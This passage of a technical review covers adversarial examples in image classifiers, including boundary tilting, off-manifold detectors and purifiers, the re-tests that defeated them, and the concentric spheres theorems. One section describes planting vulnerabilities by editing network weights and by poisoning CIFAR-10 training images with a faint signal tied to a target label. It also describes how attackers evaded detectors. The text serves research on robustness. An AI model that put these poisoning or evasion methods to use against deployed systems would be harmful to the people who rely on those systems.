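The experiment on real digits again used MNIST 3s and 7s. An SVM's parameter C sets how heavily training errors count, and a low C means strong regularisation. Tanay and Griffin trained SVMs at seven values of C, from 10⁻⁵ to 10. The deviation angle rose almost linearly with the logarithm of C, from 0.048 to 0.92 of a right angle (about 4 to 83 degrees). By the cosine formula, that brings the boundary about eight times closer to the images on average. The test error was lowest at C = 10⁻². At the three highest values, the training error approached zero while the test error rose, which is the usual sign of overfitting.

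Tanay and Griffin also checked which way the boundary tilted. They set aside the direction that joins the two average digits, sorted the other 783 directions by how much the training images vary along them, and divided these into 27 groups of 29. At moderate regularisation, the rest of the weight vector lay mostly in directions of high variance. At the three weakest levels of regularisation, directions of low variance became more prominent in it, as the tilting account predicts.

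However, the SVMs never tilted into the last five groups, where the images do not vary at all. A random direction would have about 18 percent of its squared length there. The SVMs' weight vectors had none, because each is a weighted sum of training images, and such a sum cannot have a component in a direction where none of the images has one. So these adversarial perturbations followed directions in which real digits vary a little, and avoided those that most clearly lead away from the data. This supports the claim that the boundary is close to the data, but it is weak evidence at best that adversarial examples lie off the manifold.

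The 2018 article explains how regularisation controls the tilt. The training loss depends on each image's score, which is its distance from the boundary multiplied by the length of the weight vector. When the weights are large, correctly classified images have such high scores that they contribute almost nothing to the loss. Training then concentrates on the few images it still gets wrong and tilts the boundary to fit them. When the weights are small, every image contributes, and training pushes the boundary away from the data as a whole. Tanay and Griffin trained SVMs at 81 regularisation levels for every pair of MNIST digits, whereas the earlier evidence came only from 3s and 7s. How far the boundary tilted depended on how hard the two digits were to separate.

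### Three types of adversarial example

The 2016 paper sorts the adversarial examples of linear classifiers by whether the tilt behind them improves accuracy:

- Type 0 adversarial examples affect even the nearest-centroid classifier. They exist because the two classes are not exact reflections of each other.
- Type 1 adversarial examples affect classifiers that deviate from the nearest-centroid boundary by no more than the most accurate linear classifier does. Accuracy can improve in exchange for the extra vulnerability.
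- Type 2 adversarial examples affect classifiers that deviate further than that. The extra tilt brings no accuracy that a less vulnerable classifier could not match.

In the experiment with 3s and 7s, Tanay and Griffin assigned the most strongly regularised SVM to type 0, the next three to type 1 and the last three to type 2. They attributed only type 2 to overfitting, which suitable regularisation could prevent.

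A strongly tilted boundary can also come with good performance on new data, as Tanay and Griffin found when they preprocessed the images. They rescaled every pixel to have the same variance, a standard step, and chose the value of C that gave the best performance. The deviation was 0.95 of a right angle, more than for any SVM on the raw images, yet the test error was 1.2 percent, slightly lower than before. They counted this as strong type 2 because rescaling had put a disproportionate weight on pixels that hardly vary, although the test error did not show overfitting.

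A second kind of preprocessing, PCA whitening, rescales the data to have the same variance along every principal component. This magnified rounding errors in directions that should have had no variance. The resulting SVM had a test error of 1.5 percent, but a perturbation with an L2 norm of about 10⁻¹⁸ could change its classification. Random noise could change it too, so the SVM is a poor model of deep networks, which tolerate noise well.

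### The step from two digits to deep networks

*Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018), a survey, presents boundary tilting as an account of adversarial examples in deep neural networks. Tanay and Griffin offered this account of deep networks as a hypothesis. Their proofs concern flat boundaries, and their experiments use linear SVMs. Type 2 perturbations look faint, fine-grained and meaningless to a person, like those that fool GoogLeNet, so Tanay and Griffin suggested that deep networks suffer from a non-linear equivalent of tilting, also caused by overfitting. They did not measure the tilt of any deep network, and perturbations with different causes could look equally noisy.

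The cosine formula implies that the attacker needs a larger perturbation as the tilt decreases, because the boundary is further away. *Adversarial Machine Learning in Image Classification* later incorrectly described the perturbation as getting smaller.

If overfitting also makes deep networks vulnerable to adversarial examples, stronger regularisation should make them less vulnerable. In 2018 Tanay and Griffin trained two copies of LeNet, a small convolutional network, on all ten MNIST digits, one with weight decay of 10⁻⁴ and the other with 10⁻¹. The strongly regularised copy had a lower test error, 1.2 percent compared with 1.6 percent. It also took larger perturbations to fool, and these made more sense to a human observer. But they reported that weight decay seemed to help less as models became more non-linear, and they doubted that it would solve the problem.

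Neural networks can also be sensitive to directions that an SVM ignores. *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces* (2023) analyses networks whose training data lie in a flat subspace. Each unit starts with random weights in every direction, including those perpendicular to the data. The training loss does not depend on the perpendicular weights, so they keep their starting values unless weight decay shrinks them. After T steps with step size η and decay strength λ, a fraction (1 − ηλ)ᵀ of each perpendicular weight remains. If ηλ is 0.0001, 37 percent remains after 10,000 steps. The network's sensitivity to off-manifold directions therefore comes from its initial weights rather than from overfitting.

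This may also explain part of the results Galloway and colleagues got when they enlarged MNIST digits by copying pixels, which adds many directions in which the data never vary. Enlarging the digits increased vulnerability, and weight decay removed the increase. But they attributed the effect to the scale of the loss, which grows with image size.

### Networks tilted on purpose

The tilting theorem suggests trying to make a trained network more vulnerable without changing how it handles ordinary images. Tanay, Andrews and Griffin (2018) did this in several ways in *Built-in Vulnerabilities to Imperceptible Adversarial Perturbations*.

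Tanay and Griffin began with a linear classifier for 3s and 7s, with weight vector w. They added t·u to w, where u is a direction in which MNIST images do not vary and t sets the amount of tilt. For real images u·x is zero, so the scores stay the same. But the distance from an image to its mirror image across the decision boundary is 2|w·x| / ‖w + t·u‖, which shrinks towards zero as t grows. The test error stayed at 2.0 percent as they raised t from 0 to 100.

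For a network with several layers, they used the top left pixel, which is always black in MNIST. They added one unit to each hidden layer to carry that pixel's value forward, then multiplied the value by a large number and added the result to the score for the digit 0. Real digits get exactly the same scores as before, but an arbitrarily faint grey in the corner can turn any digit into a 0.

Street View House Numbers (SVHN), a dataset of photographed digits, has no pixel that is always black. In a four-layer network for this dataset, they changed the first layer so that the 32 directions in which the images vary least strongly affected the layer's output. Test accuracy stayed at 92.0 percent, but the median L2 length of the perturbation needed to fool the network fell from 1.5 to 0.067, a factor of about 22. Before the change, some adversarial images looked like the attacker's target digit.

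This is good evidence that the tilting mechanism works in non-linear networks. Two networks with the same test accuracy can differ greatly in robustness, and the difference can come entirely from directions in which ordinary images barely vary. Tanay and colleagues concluded that low-variance directions are sufficient for adversarial vulnerabilities to exist. But they showed only that someone can create such vulnerabilities by editing the weights in a way that ordinary training does not.

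Their CIFAR-10 experiment was closer to ordinary training. The first layers of a modern convolutional network process only a few pixels at a time, which makes it hard to tilt the boundary directly, so they altered the training data instead. They made a faint signal from a photograph of apples, keeping only the part that lay in the directions in which the dataset varies least, which together account for 0.5 percent of its variance. They added this signal to some of the training images and gave all of those images the same target label. When half of the training images carried the signal, the networks averaged 94.9 percent accuracy on clean images, compared with 95.2 percent for a network trained normally. Adding the signal to other images then changed the labels the networks gave them. The attack still worked when only one training image in 1,000 carried the signal, but it was much weaker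 at one in 10,000.

So a convolutional network readily learns to use a low-variance direction if that direction predicts the label. In this experiment, the researchers had arranged for the direction to predict the label. The experiment does not settle whether natural images contain enough accidental signals of this kind to cause ordinary adversarial examples.

### Slow training in low-variance directions

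More recent work also attributes adversarial vulnerability to low-variance directions, but for almost the opposite reason. In *Effect of Ambient-Intrinsic Dimension Gap on Adversarial Vulnerability*, Haldar, Xing and Song (2024) argued that off-manifold attacks are a natural consequence of the gap between the dimension of the data and that of the input space. If so, reducing the number of input dimensions should make classifiers robust, but in practice it helps less than expected. *Adversarial Vulnerability as a Consequence of On-Manifold Inseparibility* (2024) proposes an explanation that depends on how networks train. Its published version is *Adversarial Vulnerability from On-Manifold Inseparability and Poor Off-Manifold Convergence* (Haldar, Xing and colleagues, 2026).

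In this work, "on-manifold" means high variance and "off-manifold" means low variance, so the two ideas coincide by definition. Gradient descent normally uses one step size for all directions. The step has to be small enough for the directions in which the data vary most, since the loss curves steeply there and a large step would overshoot. In low-variance directions the loss is nearly flat, and the same small step makes very little progress. For logistic regression and two-layer linear networks, Haldar and colleagues proved that the number of steps needed in the low-variance directions grows at least in proportion to

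(σ_on / σ_off)²,

where σ_on and σ_off are the standard deviations in the two kinds of direction. If they differ by a factor of 100, the low-variance directions need about 10,000 times as many steps. With the variances of 1 and 10⁻⁶ in Tanay and Griffin's example, the factor is a million.

The delay does no harm if the high-variance directions are enough to separate the classes. If the classes overlap in those directions, the classifier needs the low-variance directions to tell the remaining images apart. The loss falls quickly to a low value and then extremely slowly, so training seems finished before it is. At that point the boundary is closer to the data than it would be at the end of training. On this account, adversarial training helps partly because it spreads the training images in every direction, which raises σ_off and speeds up learning.

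Tanay and Griffin attributed vulnerability to classifiers relying too much on low-variance directions, while Haldar and colleagues attribute it to classifiers not having learned to use them properly. The two accounts disagree about what longer training should do. On data that a flat boundary can separate, logistic regression trained for long enough approaches the SVM that allows no training errors, and in the corrupted half-noise problem that was the SVM with the strongest adversarial examples. The low-variance directions in that problem contained only chance patterns in the training set, whereas those in the model Haldar and colleagues analysed contain information about the classes. Which account fits a dataset therefore depends on whether its low-variance directions contain such information.

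Their experiments suggest that longer training improves robustness. They trained convolutional networks on MNIST and on FashionMNIST, a similar dataset of clothing, for up to 1,000 passes through the data. After about ten passes, the training loss was close to zero and test accuracy hardly changed, but accuracy under PGD attacks kept rising. It rose much faster with a second-order method, which adapts the step size to the curvature in each direction. On MNIST at ε = 0.3, that method reached about 80 percent, whereas Madry's group had reported 3.5 percent for a normally trained network. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, 4,000 passes with an ordinary optimiser gave about 60 percent, against quoted figures of 0 percent for normal training and 47 percent for adversarial training.

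These results are striking, but PGD may fail against a network that is still vulnerable. A network trained long after its loss has reached zero tends to become extremely confident. Tanay and colleagues warned that when a network's output is saturated like this, the gradients an attack follows can become uninformative, and they rescaled their own networks' confidence before attacking them. An attack that does not depend on those gradients would better test whether the boundary had moved away from the data.

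The robustness gains from longer training also disappeared when the networks used batch normalisation, a common technique that rescales each unit's outputs to a standard mean and variance during training. Galloway and colleagues had already found that batch normalisation makes networks less robust in ordinary training. On CIFAR-10, it lowered one network's accuracy under a PGD attack from 52.9 to 35.7 percent, although accuracy on clean images rose slightly. Haldar and colleagues suggest that batch-normalised networks converge to a boundary that does not keep the greatest possible distance from the data. If so, slow convergence cannot be the main reason these networks are vulnerable, because they would remain vulnerable even after training had fully converged.

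## Defences and detectors built on the off-manifold claim, 2017 to 2018

If adversarial images lie off the data manifold, a defender can use a good model of ordinary images to stop them in two ways. A detector measures how far an image is from the data and rejects it if the distance is too large. A purifier replaces the image with a nearby one that fits the data better and passes that to the classifier. Several groups built defences of both kinds in 2017 and 2018, and some of these groups treated a working defence as evidence for the off-manifold claim.

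Most of these defences and detectors took the off-manifold claim as a premise. Feinman, Curtin and colleagues (2017) argued in *Detecting Adversarial Samples from Artifacts* that adversarial perturbations must lead off the manifold, because moving along it can change what an image shows and adversarial perturbations don't. This doesn't follow, because some moves along the manifold also leave what the image shows unchanged. Shifting a dSprites heart slightly to the left, for example, gives another image on the manifold that is still a heart, and a poor classifier could get it wrong.

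In *Characterizing Adversarial Subspaces Using Local Intrinsic Dimensionality*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2018) already listed being off the data manifold as one of the "known properties" of adversarial examples. They cited Tanay and Griffin, who had not measured this for any deep network.

### Detectors that use the network's features

The detector of Feinman and colleagues works on the network's last hidden layer, the list of numbers φ(x) from which the network chooses a label. They expected the manifold to have a simpler shape there than among the raw pixels. When the network gives an image x the label t, the detector compares φ(x) with the features of every training image xᵢ in class t and computes

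K(x) = Σ exp( −‖φ(x) − φ(xᵢ)‖² / σ² ).

Each training image adds almost 1 to the sum if its features are very close to those of x, and almost nothing if they are far away. The constant σ sets how quickly the contribution shrinks with distance. If K(x) is below a threshold, the detector flags x.

A second score covers adversarial images that end up close to the wrong class. The detector runs the network 50 times, switching off a random selection of units each time, and measures how much the outputs vary. Feinman and colleagues combined the two scores and reported the detector's AUC, which is the probability that it scores a random adversarial image as more suspicious than a random harmless one. The AUC was 92.6 percent on MNIST, 85.5 percent on CIFAR-10 and 90.2 percent on SVHN, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

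They also included a control that many papers of the period lacked. For each adversarial image, they made a noisy copy of the original with a perturbation of about the same size. On CIFAR-10, the adversarial image had a lower density than the noisy one in 70 to 99 percent of cases, depending on the attack.

However, K(x) measures closeness to the class that the network predicts. That class is usually right for a noisy image but always wrong for a successful adversarial image. A natural photograph of a cat that the network mistakes for a dog lies on the manifold, but its features would probably also differ from those of most training images of dogs. A low density may therefore indicate a misclassification rather than a position off the manifold.

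Ma and colleagues applied the neighbour-distance estimate of intrinsic dimension to one image at a time. They reasoned that an image just off the manifold has neighbours from several parts of the data, which together span more dimensions than any one part. At every layer of the network, they measured the distances from an image to its 20 or 30 nearest neighbours among 100 normal images, then trained a simple classifier on the resulting dimension estimates to detect adversarial images. Against the strongest attack they tried, the classifier's AUC was 99.2 percent on MNIST, 98.9 percent on CIFAR-10 and 97.6 percent on SVHN.

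Their layer-by-layer results for CIFAR-10 complicate the manifold interpretation. The off-manifold claim is about the input space, but the estimates did not separate adversarial images from the rest there. They began to do so only in the fully connected layers near the end of the network, and did so most clearly at the output.

### PixelDefend's likelihood measurements

Song, Nowozin and colleagues (2017), in *PixelDefend*, did measure the images themselves. They trained a PixelCNN, a generative model that goes through an image in a fixed order and predicts each pixel value from the ones before it. Multiplying the predicted probabilities gives the likelihood of the whole image:

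p(x) = p(x₁) · p(x₂ | x₁) · … · p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁).

The PixelCNN was trained only on clean images, without information about the classifier or the attacks. Song and colleagues used it to compare CIFAR-10 test images with adversarial copies in which no pixel value had changed by more than 8/255. They ranked each image's likelihood against those of the N training images. If T training images were no more likely than the new image, its p-value was (T + 1)/(N + 1). The p-values of clean test images were spread almost evenly between 0 and 1, as they should be for images from the same distribution as the training set. Adversarial images from all four attacks had clearly lower likelihoods.

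This was direct evidence that adversarial images are unusual as images, not just as inputs to the network they fool. But the size of the effect is easy to overrate. Song and colleagues reported likelihoods several orders of magnitude lower, but the likelihood of a CIFAR-10 image is a product of 3,072 factors, so a 1 percent drop in each factor makes the product about 26 trillion times smaller. A low likelihood also doesn't show that an image is off the manifold, since a rare natural image has a low likelihood too.

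Random noise is the more serious problem. In an appendix, Song and colleagues added noise of up to 8/255 to each pixel value of the 10,000 test images. They chose a likelihood cut-off that only 175 of the clean images fell below. Of the noisy images, 9,874 fell below it, yet the classifier still labelled 87.3 percent of the noisy images correctly, compared with 92.0 percent of the clean ones.

The p-values detected noise better than they detected two of the most effective attacks, DeepFool and the Carlini–Wagner attack, which search for very small perturbations. Those attacks cut the classifier's accuracy to 6 and 0 percent respectively. Likelihood therefore correlated more closely with the size of a perturbation than with whether it fooled the classifier.

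This is expected, since the random noise used as a baseline should also move images off the manifold. The measurements support the claim that adversarial images lie off the manifold, but they do not show that adversarial perturbations point away from it more than random ones do. They also give little support to the paper's main hypothesis, that adversarial images fool classifiers mainly because they come from outside the training distribution.

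Song and colleagues replied that tolerance of noise is a property of particular networks and is not guaranteed by the data. They described a classifier that uses the ordinary network for likely images and guesses at random for unlikely ones. By their calculation, it would classify 90.6 percent of clean images correctly but only 11.0 percent of noisy ones. This is a sound argument, much like Tanay and Griffin's tilting theorem, that the data do not determine how a classifier behaves off the manifold. It does not explain why ordinary training produces networks that tolerate perturbations in most off-manifold directions but fail badly in a few.

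### Moving images back towards the data

*MagNet* (Meng and Chen, 2017) used autoencoders trained on clean images. According to the survey *Security Matters* (2018), MagNet first rejects any image that differs too much from the autoencoder's reconstruction of it. Otherwise, the classifier receives the reconstruction, which should be closer to the manifold. MagNet picks one of several autoencoders at random for each image, which makes attacks harder to prepare. Meng and Chen took its high accuracy against the attacks of the day as evidence that their assumptions were "likely correct".

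PixelDefend uses the PixelCNN to repair images as well as to measure how likely they are. It tries to find the most likely image within a fixed distance of the one received. For CIFAR-10, each pixel value could change by at most 16 of the 255 brightness steps. An exact search is infeasible, so PixelDefend goes through the pixels in order and replaces each value with the most probable one in the permitted range.

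With attacks limited to 8/255, PixelDefend raised a normally trained network's accuracy under the strongest attack from 0 to 46 percent. Accuracy on clean images fell from 92 to 85 percent. Combining PixelDefend with adversarial training raised accuracy under attack to 70 percent, compared with 32 percent for the best competing defence in the paper.

In *Defense-GAN*, Samangouei, Kabkab and Chellappa (2018) used a generative adversarial network, or GAN. Its generator G turns a short list of random numbers, z, into an image. All the images it can produce form a surface with no more dimensions than z has numbers, so the generator provides an explicit model of the manifold. To classify an image x, Defense-GAN looks for the z that minimises

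‖G(z) − x‖².

Defense-GAN takes 200 gradient steps from each of ten random starting points to find a generated image, G(z), close to the input x. It then gives the classifier the closest G(z) instead of x. Samangouei and colleagues tested the defence on four MNIST networks against the Carlini–Wagner attack. Accuracy under attack was between 3 and 14 percent without a defence and between 92 and 99 percent with Defense-GAN.

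One side result from Samangouei and colleagues fits the manifold account less well. In a test with FGSM, accuracy fell again if the search for z ran for too many steps. They explained that the generator's image then retained some of the adversarial noise. If so, the generator could reproduce part of the perturbation, which means the perturbation did not lie entirely off the generator's surface.

### The re-tests

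A defence that stops attackers who don't know about it may still fail against those who do. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017), Carlini and Wagner re-tested ten detectors and defeated all of them. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined nine defences from a leading conference that year, including PixelDefend, Defense-GAN and the dimension estimates of Ma and colleagues. They got past six completely and one partially.

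| Method | Dataset | Original result under attack | Result in the re-test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Density and dropout detector | CIFAR-10 | AUC of 92% against a Carlini–Wagner attack | 80% of adversarial images had a higher density than the originals |
| Dimension detector | CIFAR-10 | Caught every image from an attack designed to evade it | Passed 97% of adversarial images as normal |
| PixelDefend | CIFAR-10 | 46% accuracy | 9% accuracy |
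| Defense-GAN | MNIST | 92% to 99% accuracy | 55% accuracy |

The density score failed on CIFAR-10 even against an attack that was not designed to evade it. Feinman and colleagues had used a version of the Carlini–Wagner attack that makes large changes to a few pixels, and its perturbations had an average L2 length of 2.7. Carlini and Wagner used the L2 version, which needed a length of only about 0.17 on their own CIFAR-10 network. The low densities in the original experiment may therefore have come partly from the large perturbations. The score was harder to evade on MNIST, where evasion raised the average L2 length from 2.05 to 3.81, enough for people to begin to notice the changes.

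Ma and colleagues had tried an attack that took their detector into account, but it failed. Athalye and colleagues found that the attack's search had failed because an image's nearest neighbours change as the image moves. They instead made adversarial examples that the network misclassified with high confidence, and these got past the detector even though they were not designed to. Lu, Chen and Yu (2018), in *On the Limitation of Local Intrinsic Dimensionality*, found that the dimension estimates were also ineffective for adversarial examples made on a different network. Athalye and colleagues questioned whether high local dimension is a basic property of adversarial examples or a by-product of particular attacks.

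Hendrycks and Gimpel had reported that adversarial perturbations favour low-variance directions, as the tilting account would suggest. Carlini and Wagner also tested this. On MNIST they got the same result but traced it to the border pixels, which are nearly always black in real digits and slightly grey in adversarial ones. On CIFAR-10 they found no detectable difference between real and adversarial images.

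They then projected MNIST digits onto a limited number of high-variance directions and classified them with a convolutional network. The network was no more robust than one that received the full images. This is good evidence that low-variance directions are not necessary for adversarial examples on MNIST. It is weaker evidence about off-manifold directions, which differ from low-variance directions if the manifold is curved.

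PixelDefend had seemed hard to attack because the gradient faded over the thousands of steps in the purification. Song and colleagues spent about ten hours computing 100 adversarial images, none of which worked, and invited others to try. Athalye and colleagues attacked it successfully using an approximate gradient. They also found that PixelDefend added nothing to the robustness of an adversarially trained network, which kept 47 percent accuracy on its own.

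Carlini and Wagner also defeated MagNet, in a separate paper in 2017. When Samangouei and colleagues ran the Carlini–Wagner attack on MagNet with full knowledge of the defence, accuracy on MNIST was between 2 and 4 percent. *On The Utility of Conditional Generation Based Mutual Information* (2018) reported that even attackers without such knowledge had more success when they kept the L1 norm (the sum of the sizes of all the pixel changes) small. Gu and Rigazio's autoencoder had also failed against informed attackers in 2014.

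### Adversarial examples on the generator's own surface

The re-test of Defense-GAN bears most directly on the off-manifold claim. Athalye and colleagues searched only images that the generator could produce. For every digit they tried, they found one close to the original that the classifier got wrong. A perfect projection onto the generator's surface would leave such an image unchanged and so offer no protection. The real Defense-GAN kept 55 percent accuracy against a different attack only because its search is inexact and moves even images already on the surface.

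Ilyas, Jalal and colleagues independently reached the same conclusion in *The Robust Manifold Defense* (2017). They built a nearly identical defence and found that adversarial examples on the generator's surface defeated it. They then used adversarial training to make the classifier more robust, an extension that Athalye and colleagues did not test.

An attacker who stayed on the generator's surface needed perturbations only 1.46 times as long, on average, as those needed to fool the undefended classifier. If the classifier's most sensitive direction were unrelated to the surface, restricting the attack to k of the n dimensions should multiply the required length by about √(n/k), provided the classifier is roughly linear over these short distances. For MNIST, a factor of 1.46 corresponds to a k of about 370, well above the estimates of 7 to 152. By this rough calculation, the classifier was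 more sensitive along the generator's surface than would be expected by chance, which is the opposite of what the off-manifold claim implies.

### What a defence can and cannot prove

Meng and Chen were too quick to infer from a working defence that their theory was correct, because a defence can work for other reasons. It may only hide the gradient that attackers rely on, as PixelDefend did, or it may just smooth the image, which can remove faint noise whether or not the manifold claim is true. The PixelDefend experiments included feature squeezing, which reduces the number of colours and blurs the image slightly, without any model of the data. Against the Carlini–Wagner attack on CIFAR-10, PixelDefend and feature squeezing both kept 78 percent accuracy. Against an iterated version of FGSM, accuracy was 0 percent with feature squeezing and 46 percent with PixelDefend, so the PixelCNN did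 contribute something.

The failures do not refute the off-manifold claim either. When an attack on a purifier succeeds, the classifier misclassifies the purified image. That image may be on the manifold, which would mean the classifier makes mistakes there, or it may still be slightly off the manifold because the purifier's model is inaccurate. The same doubt applies to the digits from the GAN, since a generator can produce images that no one would write.

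For photographs, it is very hard to tell which explanation is right. Kindermans and Staats (2022), in *When adversarial examples are excusable*, point out that different lenses and compression methods leave their own traces in ordinary photographs, so even a visible distortion does not prove that an image is unnatural. They avoided this problem by creating a dataset whose manifold they knew exactly. Each image shows a curve, and the classifier must decide whether the curve crosses itself. A formula turns a list of numbers into the curve, so changing those numbers always gives another valid image. A program can then compute the correct label for that image.

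They trained a network on 66 million of these images, and it classified 98.75 percent of new ones correctly. An attack on the pixels with an L2 limit of 0.15 reduced accuracy to 12.86 percent. When the attack could change only the numbers that define the curve, accuracy was still 94.8 percent at the most damaging of nine attack sizes. Many of the remaining errors involved curves that were also hard for people to judge.

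This result supports the off-manifold claim much more strongly than any of the defences did, because it does not depend on a learned model of the data. But it comes from an artificial task with about 55 times as many training images as ImageNet. When trained on around 33,000 images, the same network misclassified more than 10 percent of ordinary test images, all of which lie on the manifold.

### Purifiers and detectors since 2018

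Newer purifiers replace the PixelCNN or GAN with a diffusion model. Nie and colleagues introduced the best-known version in 2022. It adds random noise to the image, then uses the diffusion model to remove it. The noise masks a small perturbation whether it points along the manifold or away from it, so the defence's success would not by itself support the off-manifold claim. The process is also random and takes many steps, and both features had misled earlier evaluations. Nie's group tested the defence against attackers who knew how it worked, but Lee and Kim used a stronger attack in 2023 and found it considerably less robust than first reported.

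Detectors have moved from image classifiers to models that connect images with text. In *GeoDetect*, Hasanebrahimi, Huang and colleagues (2026) scored the internal representations of models such as CLIP by density, neighbour distance, local dimension and other measures. They argue that attacks push these representations off the manifold of clean ones. Their proof assumes an attacker who moves a representation as far as possible from the clean distribution, so it does not cover an attacker who also tries to stay close to that distribution.

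The scores often separated adversarial images from clean ones almost perfectly when the attacker ignored the detector. On Flickr30k, a set of captioned photographs, the neighbour-distance score had an AUC of 99.75 percent for the model ALBEF. This fell to 51.4 percent, close to chance, when the attacker took the score into account. The local-dimension score did better against such attackers, with an AUC between 70 and 95 percent in most settings. But for one version of CLIP it dropped from 99.4 to 31.6 percent, meaning that the detector usually rated adversarial images as more normal than clean ones. Hasanebrahimi and colleagues describe the method as robust to informed attackers, but these figures do not support that claim.

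## Errors on the manifold itself: the concentric spheres experiment (Gilmer et al., 2018)

When attackers fooled classifiers with digits from a GAN, it was unclear whether those digits lay on the true data manifold, because nobody knows exactly where that manifold is. Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) avoided this problem in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (often cited as *Adversarial Spheres*) by creating a dataset whose manifold has an exact formula. Their networks made no errors on millions of random test points, yet there were errors on the manifold close to typical data points.

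### Two spheres and an attack that stays on them

Each data point is a vector of n = 500 numbers. Half of the points have length 1 and the other half have length 1.3, so the data lie on two concentric spheres. The classifier predicts which sphere a point is on. To draw a point, Gilmer and colleagues took 500 independent values from a normal distribution and rescaled the vector to length 1 or 1.3, which spreads the points evenly over each sphere. A classifier can be perfect by comparing a point's length with any threshold between 1 and 1.3. A threshold of 1.15 leaves the widest margin, 0.15 on each side.

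Their attack is PGD with one change. After every step, it rescales the point to its original length, which puts it back on its sphere. The true label cannot change, because all points on a sphere belong to the same class. If the network's prediction changes from right to wrong, the attack has found an error on the manifold without using a learned model of the data.

### No errors in 20 million tests

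The first network had two hidden layers of 1,000 ReLU units, which pass on positive inputs and output zero for negative ones. Gilmer and colleagues trained it on 50 million points, and it made no mistakes when they tested it on 10 million new points from each sphere.

The attack nevertheless found errors on the inner sphere, at a mean L2 distance of 0.18 from random starting points. Two random points on that sphere are typically about 1.41 apart, and the closest pair among 10,000 random points was 1.25 apart, about seven times the mean distance to the errors found. The attack doesn't always find the nearest error, so the mean distance to the nearest error may be even smaller.

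Flat slices through the centre, in which the spheres appear as circles, show how the errors could go unnoticed. In a slice along two random directions, the network's boundary was close to the ideal circle of radius 1.15. In a slice along two directions the attack had found, the network misclassified the entire outer circle. Such slices take up a tiny part of a 500-dimensional space, so random test points almost never fall in them.

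The result depended on the dimension. Gilmer and colleagues repeated the training with n from 10 to 100, in steps of 10. At 90 dimensions and below, the attack no longer found any errors once the network had trained for long enough, though it may have missed some. At 100 dimensions it still found errors, at a mean distance of about 0.7.

### An ellipsoid with most of its axes wrong

Gilmer and colleagues then trained a simpler network, whose decision boundary they could check exactly. Its hidden units square their inputs. After a rotation of the axes, its output is

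α₁z₁² + α₂z₂² + … + α₅₀₀z₅₀₀² − 1,

and it assigns a point to the outer sphere if this is positive. The boundary is an ellipsoid that crosses the i-th axis at a distance of 1/√αᵢ from the centre. The network is perfect if every crossing lies between the two spheres, which means that every αᵢ is between 1/1.3² = 0.592 and 1. If some αᵢ is 1.2, the ellipsoid crosses that axis at 0.91, inside the inner sphere, and the network misclassifies the part of the inner sphere around that axis.

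When trained on as many fresh points as the ReLU network, this network learned a perfect boundary. When trained on only a million points, it again made no errors on 20 million test points, but most of its axes were wrong. The paper's text gives 325 wrong axes out of 500 and an estimated error rate of 10⁻²⁰, while a figure caption gives 394 and 10⁻¹¹.

Such a network can be accurate because a random point's squared length is spread over all 500 axes. On the inner sphere each zᵢ² averages 1/500, so the weighted sum is close to the average of the αᵢ. On the outer sphere it is close to 1.69 times that average. Suppose half of the αᵢ are 0.4 and the other half are 1.2. The network then misclassifies points along every axis, but the average of the αᵢ is 0.8, so the sum for a random point is about 0.8 on the inner sphere and 1.35 on the outer one. By the paper's normal approximation, this network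 would misclassify fewer than one in a trillion random points on either sphere.

An attacker can still fool the classifier easily. A typical point on the inner sphere has half of its squared length along the axes with αᵢ = 1.2. Moving the point only 0.26 along the sphere can raise that share to three quarters, which brings the sum to 1.

Training moved the quadratic network away from a perfect solution. When Gilmer and colleagues started the network with every αᵢ in the correct range, adversarial examples appeared within 1,000 training steps. The average loss kept falling, because greater confidence on typical points lowers it, while the worst-case loss rose rapidly.

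### How an error rate limits the distance to an error

Gilmer and colleagues proved that this closeness is unavoidable for any classifier that makes errors on the sphere. If a classifier has accuracy p on the inner sphere, with p at least one half, the average distance from a random point to the nearest error is at most of the order of

Φ⁻¹(p)/√n.

Here Φ⁻¹(p) is defined so that a share p of a normal distribution lies below the point Φ⁻¹(p) standard deviations above the mean. The limit does not depend on the type of model or how it was trained.

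The proof uses an isoperimetric inequality, related to the fact that a circle encloses a given area with the shortest possible boundary. Among all error sets of a given size, a single round cap, like the ice around a pole, has the greatest average distance from points on the sphere.

In high dimensions, even a cap is close to almost every point on the sphere. On an ordinary globe, a cap with 1 percent of the surface reaches only about 11 degrees from the pole. On a sphere in 500 dimensions, each coordinate of a random point has a standard deviation of about 1/√500, or 0.045, so nearly all points are close to the equator for any choice of pole. A cap that holds 1 percent of the points starts 2.33 standard deviations from the equator (Φ⁻¹(0.99) = 2.33), which is a distance of 2.33/√500, or about 0.10. A classifier with a 1 percent error rate has an error within about 0.10 of an average point,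 however its errors are arranged.

The limit rises slowly as the error rate falls. Reducing the error rate 10,000-fold, from 1 percent to one in a million, only about doubles the limit, to 0.21.

Gilmer and colleagues compared the limit with 60 trained networks, which were quadratic networks, small ReLU networks and ReLU networks with 29 million parameters. Wherever the error rate was high enough to measure, the mean distance was close to the theorem's maximum. So these networks were not unusually fragile for their error rates, and making them much more robust on this dataset would require reducing those already tiny rates.

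### The same argument for other data

Other groups proved similar theorems in 2018, for different data and with different definitions of an adversarial example. In *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning*, Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody (2018) proved a general version for any data distribution with "concentration of measure", meaning that any set holding at least half of the data is close to nearly all of it. If a classifier's error rate is not too small, widening its error region slightly makes it cover half of the data, and widening it slightly again makes it cover almost all of the data. Such distributions include data spread evenly on a sphere and any list of n independent features, where changing on the order of √n features is enough to cause an error.

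Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, put all the classes on one sphere and did not assume that the classifier makes errors. If a class takes up at most half of the sphere, then a random point x from it is either misclassified or within a distance ε of a different label, with probability at least

1 − V·√(π/8)·exp(−(n − 1)ε²/2).

V is the ratio of the class's highest density to the uniform density. If two classes each fill half of a sphere in 500 dimensions, V is 2, and at ε = 0.1 the probability is about 90 percent. But this also holds for a perfect classifier, because the theorem includes every change of label, even a correct one. In the concentric spheres experiment, moving along a sphere never changes the true label.

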